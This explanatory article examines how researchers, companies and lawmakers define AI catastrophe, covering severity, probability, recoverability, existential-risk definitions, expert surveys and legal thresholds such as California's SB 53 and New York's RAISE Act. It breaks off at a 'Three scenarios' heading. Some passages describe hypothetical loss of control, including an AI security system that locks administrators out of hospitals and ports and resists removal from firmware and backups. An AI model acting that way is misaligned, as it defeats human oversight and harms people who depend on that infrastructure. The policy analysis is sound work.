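# What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how to weigh severity, probability and recoverability

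## What the disagreement is about

An AI catastrophe is a very large harm that artificial intelligence causes or helps people cause. Researchers use the term for a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack that shuts down banks and power stations, and the loss of human control over an AI system. The term has no settled meaning. Some definitions start at a million deaths and others at the end of humanity. People who accept the same definition still disagree about how likely such an event is and whether the world could recover from it.

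In December 2023 the Singapore government and the Topos Institute, a research organisation, brought together 42 people from governments, companies and universities for the first Singapore Conference on AI. The delegates, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, voted a list of 170 questions down to twelve in three days (Topos Institute, 2024, *SCAI*). The ninth was how the world can mitigate the catastrophic risks and ongoing harms of AI when opinions differ on their "severity, probability, time sensitivity, and recoverability" (Singapore Ministry of Communications and Information, 2023, *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI*). Some delegates had come worried about short-term social harms and others about a threat to human existence.

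In their commentary, *SCAI Question 9*, the delegates wrote that answering the question first requires a way to identify which harms are catastrophic. For each such harm, they would then ask what the warning signs are, who should watch for them, when the harm might come, who decides whether the risk is worth taking, and what recovery would cost. They listed consensus on what constitutes a "catastrophe" among the challenges, along with judging how likely the various catastrophes are and how far off. They also noted that a society that cannot settle on one kind of catastrophe has to prepare for several, which takes more people and money. The foreword to *The SCAI Questions* (2023) adds that the text does not necessarily represent any single delegate's view, so the delegates' agreement on the question is not evidence that they agree on the answer.

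Warnings in late 2026 have made the question pressing. In November, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, both enthusiasts and critics, expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks on companies and critical infrastructure over the next 18 months. *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, an article in Entrepreneur, reported that many insiders at AI companies expect a catastrophic event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack on finance, the internet, power or water.

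### One attack on a power grid, measured four ways

Suppose that hackers use AI to find flaws in the control systems of electric utilities and then cut the power. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that nobody has yet done this on a large scale in the United States. But a senior energy official told McDonnell that hackers have probably already entered the networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting for a moment of their choosing. Europe came closer in December 2025. Britain and other European states accused Russia of an attack on Poland's grid that could have left about 500,000 people without power in winter if it had succeeded, according to the Romanian report *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită pentru atacuri asupra infrastructurii esențiale*.

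*Severity* is how much harm an event does if it happens, in deaths, money or damage to institutions. The severity of an attack on the power grid depends on the scenario. In one scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), about 1 million customers lose power. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers a much larger attack that causes $100 billion in damage. It estimates that this would take a blackout of roughly a week for around 100 million people, some ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

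*Probability* is the chance that an event happens within a stated period, so an estimate means little unless it specifies both. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's described a cyberattack that would black out 15 US states and leave 93 million people without power. Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's gave it a benchmark return period of 1 in 200, which in insurers' usage is a chance of about 0.5% in any one year. In November 2026 Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that their firm, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, was managing money on a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing" attack within the next year. The later figure is more than sixty times the earlier one. Part of that gap may reflect eleven years of progress in AI, but part of it exists because the Lloyd's figure is for a particular blackout, while Bridgewater's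 covers any attack that destabilises the economy.

*Recoverability* is whether, how fast and how fully the world could return to a comparable condition after an event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a scenario in which an AI security system locks human administrators out of hospitals, ports and other infrastructure. The cost is comparable to that of a severe hurricane, with Hurricane Sandy in 2012 as the lower bound. But a hurricane passes, while the AI in the scenario stays in firmware and backups and resists removal, so recovery can be much harder even when the cost is the same.

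At the far end of the scale there is no repair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Severe disruption is not permanent loss, on this account, so long as people, enough of civilisation's capacity and meaningful human agency survive or can return. Write C for the catastrophe, E for the permanent loss, and Q for the chance of avoiding E once C has happened. Then

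P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where the last term covers a permanent loss that arrives without the specified catastrophe. If C has a 10% chance over some period and Q is 95%, the path through catastrophe carries a 0.5% chance of permanent loss. Better preparation that raises Q to 99% cuts this to 0.1%, although catastrophes are as frequent as before.

The *time horizon* is when the harm could arrive, and so how long people have to prepare. The Singapore delegates called this "time sensitivity" and gave rough estimates. They thought AI-assisted cybercrime was already happening and an AI-driven economic collapse was plausible in the near future (The Straits Times, 2023, *Global players list 12 most urgent concerns that AI poses to mankind*). The same probability can fit different horizons. A 10% chance of a grid attack over ten years could mean about 1% in each year, or almost no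 risk until the ninth year. Utilities should harden their systems now in the first case, but in the second they could wait to replace old control equipment until it wears out.

### Where agreement on two quantities is not enough

Two officials must decide whether to spend $200 million a year on protecting the grid. For simplicity, suppose the programme would stop the attack altogether. The officials compare its cost with the *expected harm*, which is severity multiplied by probability.

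Even if they agree that an attack would cost $10 billion and that the grid would recover fully, they can still disagree about the programme because they assign the attack different probabilities. At 1 in 200 a year, the figure Lloyd's used for its own scenario, the expected harm is $50 million a year and the programme is a waste of money. At one in three, the expected harm is about $3.3 billion a year and the programme is well worth its cost.

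Or they agree on a 1 in 100 chance each year and on full recovery, but one expects a loss of $10 billion and the other $100 billion. The expected harm is then $100 million or $1 billion a year, and again they vote differently. However, the larger scenario is not always the more useful one to plan around. GovAI concluded that its $100 billion attack scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards against it. An AI that let unskilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out but, outside open conflict, seem to hold back for fear of retaliation. GovAI thought that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which look qualitatively easier, might make a better threshold.

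The officials can also disagree about recoverability. Suppose they agree on a probability of 1 in 100 a year and $10 billion of damage in the first month. One expects the utilities to be back to normal by the end of that month. The other thinks the attackers' code will survive in the backups, so that operators can never fully trust their controls again. The optimist would spend the money on spare equipment and practice restarts, while the pessimist expects restarts to fail and would spend it on keeping intruders out. Some of this difference could be counted in the severity figure as later losses, and severity and recoverability do overlap, since GovAI's $100 billion estimate is already based on a blackout of about a week. But a cost estimate needs an end date, and the pessimist thinks the losses may not have one.

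### Words, the world and values

Some disputes about catastrophe are about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to identify and resolve them. The two sides stop using the contested word and look for something they still disagree about. If they find nothing, they were arguing about the word.

Researchers who expect the same outcome can disagree about whether it is a catastrophe because they define the word differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about catastrophic harms such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for widespread harms that affect about 10% of the global population, some 800 million people, and still allow eventual recovery. A grid attack that caused $110 billion in damage and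 blacked out 100 million people would be a catastrophe under MIT's definition but would affect far too few people to be one under the other.

Institutions attach duties to labels like "catastrophe", so people who argue over the word may really be arguing over the duties. The US government grades cyber incidents on a scale whose top level is an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services. According to SecurityWeek, any incident at level three or above counts as "significant" and triggers a national response. Some AI laws similarly use a threshold of deaths or dollars to decide which risks a company must manage.

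Other disputes are about what will happen and why, and no choice of definition would settle them. Entrepreneur reported one such dispute in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". These disputes can be about people as well as technology. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, believes that the defenders of infrastructure can win but will not, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Someone could agree with Lee about the technology but disagree about what people will do.

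People who agree on the forecasts can still disagree about values. Suppose a health ministry can prevent only one of two harms. Cyberattacks on hospitals will almost certainly kill ten people a year. A national blackout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000. The expected deaths are ten a year in both cases. One minister wants to save the people who will almost certainly die, while another gives extra weight to a disaster that could break public order. More data on hospitals or power lines would not settle their disagreement. Gulf News reports a complaint that attention to human extinction distracts from job losses and from machines that discriminate against minorities. This complaint involves a similar choice, though the people who make it often also doubt that extinction is likely.

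In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present facts and only 11.1% values, which leaves about 4% for definitions.

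Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists in the sample, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues argue that new evidence can settle disputes about forecasts and research can narrow disputes about causes, while disputes about definitions and values call for translation or negotiation.

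Their figures describe what podcast guests said, which may differ from what the guests privately think. The figures also come from a debate about existential risk, where the worst outcome, extinction, is fairly clear. "Catastrophe" is a looser word, so disputes over what words mean probably make up more than 4% of the wider argument.

### Four views of what a catastrophe is

Experts who use the word "catastrophe" tend to hold one of four views, or some mixture of them. Some reserve it for permanent loss, meaning human extinction or some comparably final ruin of humanity's future, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines in several ways in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Others apply it to any event that passes a stated number of deaths or dollars, whether or not the world recovers. A third group thinks many smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe without one decisive event, which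 is why the Singapore delegates warned of a "boiling frog" and why *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control separately from the sudden kind. A fourth group thinks "catastrophe" is an overstatement because society can absorb and repair most of the harm AI can do, as it has repaired the damage from earlier technologies.

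## Catastrophe as a permanent loss

Some people reserve the word "catastrophe" for permanent loss, which they call an *existential catastrophe*. This definition excludes even some disasters with enormous death tolls. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be horrific, but it would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a century. The Black Death and the world wars don't count either, because humanity recovered from them.

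The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which applies the term to any risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or suffer the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and describes three forms it could take: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed for good, and a world where civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form.

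Bostrom's own classification is based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity could die out before reaching it, stagnate below it for ever, reach it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it well and then ruin everything. One of his examples of the flawed kind is a world, possibly an immensely rich one, where machines have replaced people but have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

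### Why losing everyone is far worse than losing nearly everyone

Bostrom takes the main argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million people alive. If they died too, the toll would rise by only about 1%, but everyone who might have descended from them would also be lost. Parfit pointed out that civilisation is a few thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. That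 is more than a million for every person now alive. By comparison, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust hardly show on a graph of world population.

The argument assumes that the survivors of the 99% war have a fair chance of rebuilding. If they were certain to die out or to live at subsistence level forever, the 99% war would also be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference in badness between the two wars would disappear. So the view depends on evidence about recovery as well as on the value of future lives.

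### From extinction to expected value

Greaves starts with the extinction of the human species and refines this definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The extinction has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and an end that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe. The definition isn't limited to humans because it need not be a loss if our descendants evolved into something other than *Homo sapiens*, or if intelligent, sentient machines took our place.

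Counting only extinction as a catastrophe leaves out much of what worries people. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth through mass surveillance and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage came when the regime took over and closed off every other future, but under an extinction-only definition the catastrophe is the eruption.

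A wider definition has to measure how much value an event destroys. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if everyone died at once and painlessly. One option is then to judge an event by what actually follows from it. But if a dictator used AI to seize the whole world, nobody could be sure that this was an existential catastrophe while the regime might still fall. Trivial acts could also qualify, since helping a stranger across the road changes who meets whom and so who is born, and might lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, but thinks the label is harmless in practice, because nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help might have been just as disastrous.

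The other option is to judge by *expected value*, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

V<sub>before</sub> − V<sub>event</sub> > α × (V<sub>before</sub> − V<sub>extinction</sub>)

where V<sub>before</sub> is the expected value of the future before the event, V<sub>event</sub> is what it becomes if the event happens, V<sub>extinction</sub> is what it becomes if everyone dies at once, and α is some large fraction.

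For example, suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictator 5, and extinction 0, and that the expected value before the takeover was 80. If the regime has a 1% chance of falling, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed about 93% of the future's expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even though escape is possible. If the regime later falls, the expected value rises sharply, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a gain of that size an "existential eucatastrophe".

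The same example shows what is wrong with "potential", the word that Bostrom and Ord use. One natural reading of it is the value of the best future that is still possible. After the takeover that is still 100, because the regime might fall, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Another reading is the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can. That leaves out what makes a permanent dictatorship frightening, which is that people would not act as well as they can. Greaves concludes that "potential" makes sense only if it means expected value, and that it is clearer to use that term.

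Under this definition, recoverability is part of severity, because the amount of value the event destroys depends partly on the chance of recovery.

### Whose probabilities count

Expected values need probabilities, and Greaves considers several kinds. If the definition used a person's own confidence, a bad day that made them gloomy about the future could itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers *evidential probabilities*, those the available evidence supports regardless of how anyone feels. Greaves accepts that evaluators with different evidence can then reach different verdicts on the same event.

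Evidence of a catastrophe can also arrive late. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world with AI so powerful that nobody can ever overthrow it, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else still has hope. If people later learned the truth, they would expect a much worse future, so a definition based only on expectations would date the catastrophe to the discovery. Greaves instead asks what each event would cause, and so dates the catastrophe to the takeover, which causes the loss that the discovery reveals.

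Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, the real chances whether or not anyone knows them. This also places the catastrophe at the time of the takeover. But it is hard to say which level of description determines the real chances. If physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1. At the level of politics, it still makes sense to say, as President Kennedy did, that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves finds the choice between levels an unhelpful complication.

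The last condition, permanence, excludes disasters that are enormous but brief. In one hypothetical case, a sadist creates more people this century than will live in all the centuries after 2200, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. This could destroy as much expected value as extinction, but the world recovers. Greaves's preferred definition is therefore the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

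### How much loss is enough

Greaves deliberately leaves the fraction α vague, and suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. If the dictatorship above had a 30% chance of falling, the takeover would destroy about 58% of the future's expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not at 90%.

Researchers disagree about how much value must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 44 people who work on long-term AI risk estimated the chance that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. A reader asked whether a future 99.9% as good as possible might count. The survey's organiser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that losing a single galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe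 but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would. Others in the discussion thought that "drastic" meant losing most of the value, perhaps 90%. One respondent had given a probability of 20% as a compromise between a lower estimate for ruined futures alone and a higher one that also included futures far better than the present but well short of the best.

The organiser defended the vague wording by arguing that many AI disasters would destroy at least 98% of the future's value, so the exact threshold hardly matters. That is true for someone who expects only disasters of that kind, but the choice of threshold could greatly change the estimate of someone who thinks a mediocre future is likely.

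Another team surveyed 75 people around the same time, using Bostrom's definition. The respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. The MIRI researcher's survey had asked only about harm from AI systems that do not do what their deployers intended. That question is narrower, so the estimates should have been lower, but the mean was 40% and the median 30%.

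The surveys also differed in more than wording. MIRI staff, whose mean answer was 80%, were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. The second survey also offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have lowered people's answers. Without the MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, the first survey's mean falls to 28%, close to the second's, but its median is still 26%, compared with 10% in the second. Differences in who answered therefore explain much of the gap between the means but little of the gap between the medians. To find out how much the definition matters, someone would have to ask the same people about losses of 10%, 50% and 90%.

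Intermediate futures also affect which actions are best. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that nobody should follow it exclusively unless likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, which they doubt. The coming century could lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power for a very long time, and people could improve what gets locked in even if doing so prevented no existential catastrophe. A commenter on the forum version of their summary, *Against Maxipok*, answered that the rule can be useful even if its strong form is false. Bostrom never offered it as more than a rule of thumb, so the criticism counts more against sorting all futures into "catastrophe" and "OK" than against preventing extinction.

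### Objections and replies

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the definitions contain the unstated values of a small group, who look forward to technologically enhanced descendants and want as much happiness in the universe as possible. Under Bostrom's classification, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Ord tries to stay neutral by leaving "potential" open, so that humanity can first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is.

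Bostrom answers that people who do not know what the best future looks like have a strong reason to preserve their ability to find out, which an existential catastrophe would take away. This argument works well for extinction, which closes every option, but less well for other cases, where protecting one option can close another. For example, someone who hopes to overcome human biology would see slowing technology as a loss, while someone who fears advanced AI would see it as a precaution. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, but they expect far more disagreement about other outcomes.

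Cremer and Kemp also complain that nobody could use the definitions for a repeatable risk assessment, since they do not specify how large the loss must be or how certain its permanence. Greaves's formula makes these gaps easier to see, but someone still has to supply α and the probabilities. Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of what could cause extinction or global catastrophe from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. Journalists have repeatedly confused the terms, reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord partly meet this objection by recommending the plain term "extinction risk" wherever it will do.

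Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens. Societies usually make dangerous things safer by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and preventing a repeat. Because this is impossible with existential catastrophes, Bostrom concludes that people must get their precautions right the first time. It is also impossible to check forecasts of these catastrophes against a track record. Cremer and Kemp think this has led researchers to rank speculative dangers such as AI above better-documented ones such as climate change.

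Bostrom replies that a lack of data is not evidence of safety. If you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, it may be wise to stay out. This justifies caution but does not establish how much, and Bostrom admits that people could use speculative fears to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on freedom.

The most basic objection is that the argument from the value of the future rests on contested claims about people who do not exist yet. The argument is strongest if a world is better the more happy lives it contains. It is much less clear that the absence of future generations is a loss on person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Someone who cares far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness may not see it as a loss either. Greaves notes that people with either view may still want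 a concept of existential catastrophe, because a permanent worldwide tyranny would be terrible on their views too.

Defenders also offer reasons that do not depend on adding up future lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project that people owe some loyalty to. Bostrom also suggests that the living may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them.

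The simplest reply is that concern for people now alive is enough reason to object to extinction. Extinction in the near future would kill everyone, including everyone's children. Bostrom reasons that if killing a few people is wrong and killing more is no less wrong, killing everybody is presumably wrong too. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose work Cremer and Kemp discuss, objects to extinction because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

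This reply gives anyone a good reason to prevent extinction, but it does not support Parfit's comparison. If only people now alive matter, the war that kills everyone is about 1% worse than the war that kills 99%, and a pandemic that killed half of humanity would be about half as bad as extinction. There would be little reason to have a special word for permanent losses rather than count the dead. Setting permanent losses apart requires caring at least somewhat about what happens after everyone now alive has died.

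## Catastrophe as a number of deaths or dollars

Lawmakers need a definition of catastrophe that a company can apply before it releases a model and a court can apply afterwards. No court can measure the lost value of humanity's future, so lawmakers set a *catastrophe threshold*, a number of deaths or dollars above which a harm counts as catastrophic.

### The 50-person line in state law

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers *frontier models*, which take more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives the full definition. A *catastrophic risk* is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to one of two harms:

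- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

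Harm does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, from lawful activity by the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute. Falling share prices don't count as property damage, so a stock market crash could wipe out a trillion dollars without reaching the threshold. If an AI acting on its own stole $1.1 billion from a bank, that would cross the threshold even if nobody was hurt.

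The definition counts serious injuries equally with deaths, although people often shorten it to "50 deaths". An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify.

The definition determines which risks the law's duties cover, while computing power and revenue determine which companies have those duties. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any such risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The law also protects safety staff who report that a catastrophic risk is endangering the public.

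When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, it initially set a different threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the bill also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

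Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then reached a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and, in March 2026, the amendments that rewrote it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

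The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as rewritten, repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. The policy analyst Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the test of causation also changed. The old version required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it, whereas a material contribution is now enough. The law therefore classes more risks as catastrophic than the original version did, but it requires less of developers because it no longer bans them from deploying dangerous models.

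California also lowered its threshold. A 2025 Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that set it at more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives the final figure as 50. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the catastrophe threshold, so inflation will slowly lower the $1 billion figure in real terms unless legislators change it.

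### The federal bills

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with the same threshold. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt.

The bill's threshold would also have heavier consequences. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The largest developers would have to hire independent evaluators to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk and still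 be acceptable if its benefits were large enough. The bill would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

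Other proposals don't define catastrophe by a number of deaths or dollars. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define by capabilities such as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would make companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it was still unclear on December 1 what shape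 AI legislation would take, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

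Nobody can test a model for thousands of deaths, so OpenAI uses that number to choose which abilities to test for. An ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it meets five criteria. It must be measurable, have a plausible route to harm, and be able to cause severe harm in some scenario. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not cause it in the same way with older tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI then sets thresholds within each category. In biology, one threshold is whether a model can help a novice create a known biological threat. A model that reaches it needs safeguards before release.

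The fifth criterion requires a harm to be either sudden or irreparable, so it excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. It therefore gives some weight to recoverability, but it does not rank a permanent loss above a temporary one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An incident that killed 200 people, for example, would be catastrophic under the Frontier Governance Framework but too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

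The newer framework also adds a category that deaths and dollars do not capture, harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks it can mostly handle manipulation better by monitoring models after release.

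### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the same magnitudes, which are far above the threshold in the bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its thresholds on what a model can do instead of on death toll. It lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, including levels for harmful manipulation.

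The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It concerns "systemic risk", which has no minimum number of deaths or dollars. Companies that sign the safety chapter must look for other risks besides the four they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

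The Code lists features that help to identify a systemic risk, including harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, spreads quickly or sets off further harms, but a risk can be systemic without being irreversible. Irreversibility also shortens one of the reporting deadlines. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death.

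### Academic thresholds

Researchers who study global disasters have set much higher thresholds. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison counted an asteroid impact as globally catastrophic if it killed more than a quarter of humanity, which would be about 2 billion people today. Forecasting studies often use 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković thought that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not, but they did not specify where between these the threshold falls.

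These thresholds suit research on whether civilisation could survive a disaster. They would make poor triggers for regulation, because a government that acted only on risks to 800 million people would ignore an engineered pathogen likely to kill 10 million.

### What the lines imply about lives and money

If a threshold includes both a number of deaths and a dollar amount of damage, dividing the dollars by the deaths gives the damage that would count as much as one death.

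| Definition | Deaths | Dollars | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's survey of experts | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
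| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands, including grave injuries | hundreds of billions | roughly $100 million |
| Hypothetical mix of SB 53's deaths and MIT's dollars | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

Each definition has two thresholds, and meeting either one is enough. Its writers may have picked the two numbers for unrelated reasons, and none of them proposed the last column as the price of a life. Where a definition also counts injuries, the column gives dollars per person killed or injured.

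Still, the ratio affects which trigger matters in practice. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed around 1,400 people. A disaster like that would easily pass MIT's dollar test but reach only about 0.1% of its death threshold, so MIT's definition mostly picks out expensive disasters. Under the hypothetical mix, the dollar test would hardly ever matter, because almost any event that cost $100 billion would already have killed or injured 50 people.

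SB 53's figure is close to the values US regulators use to weigh the cost of safety rules. The Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. This means neither of the law's two tests is much easier to reach than the other, though it doesn't show that 50 is the right number.

### Three scenarios

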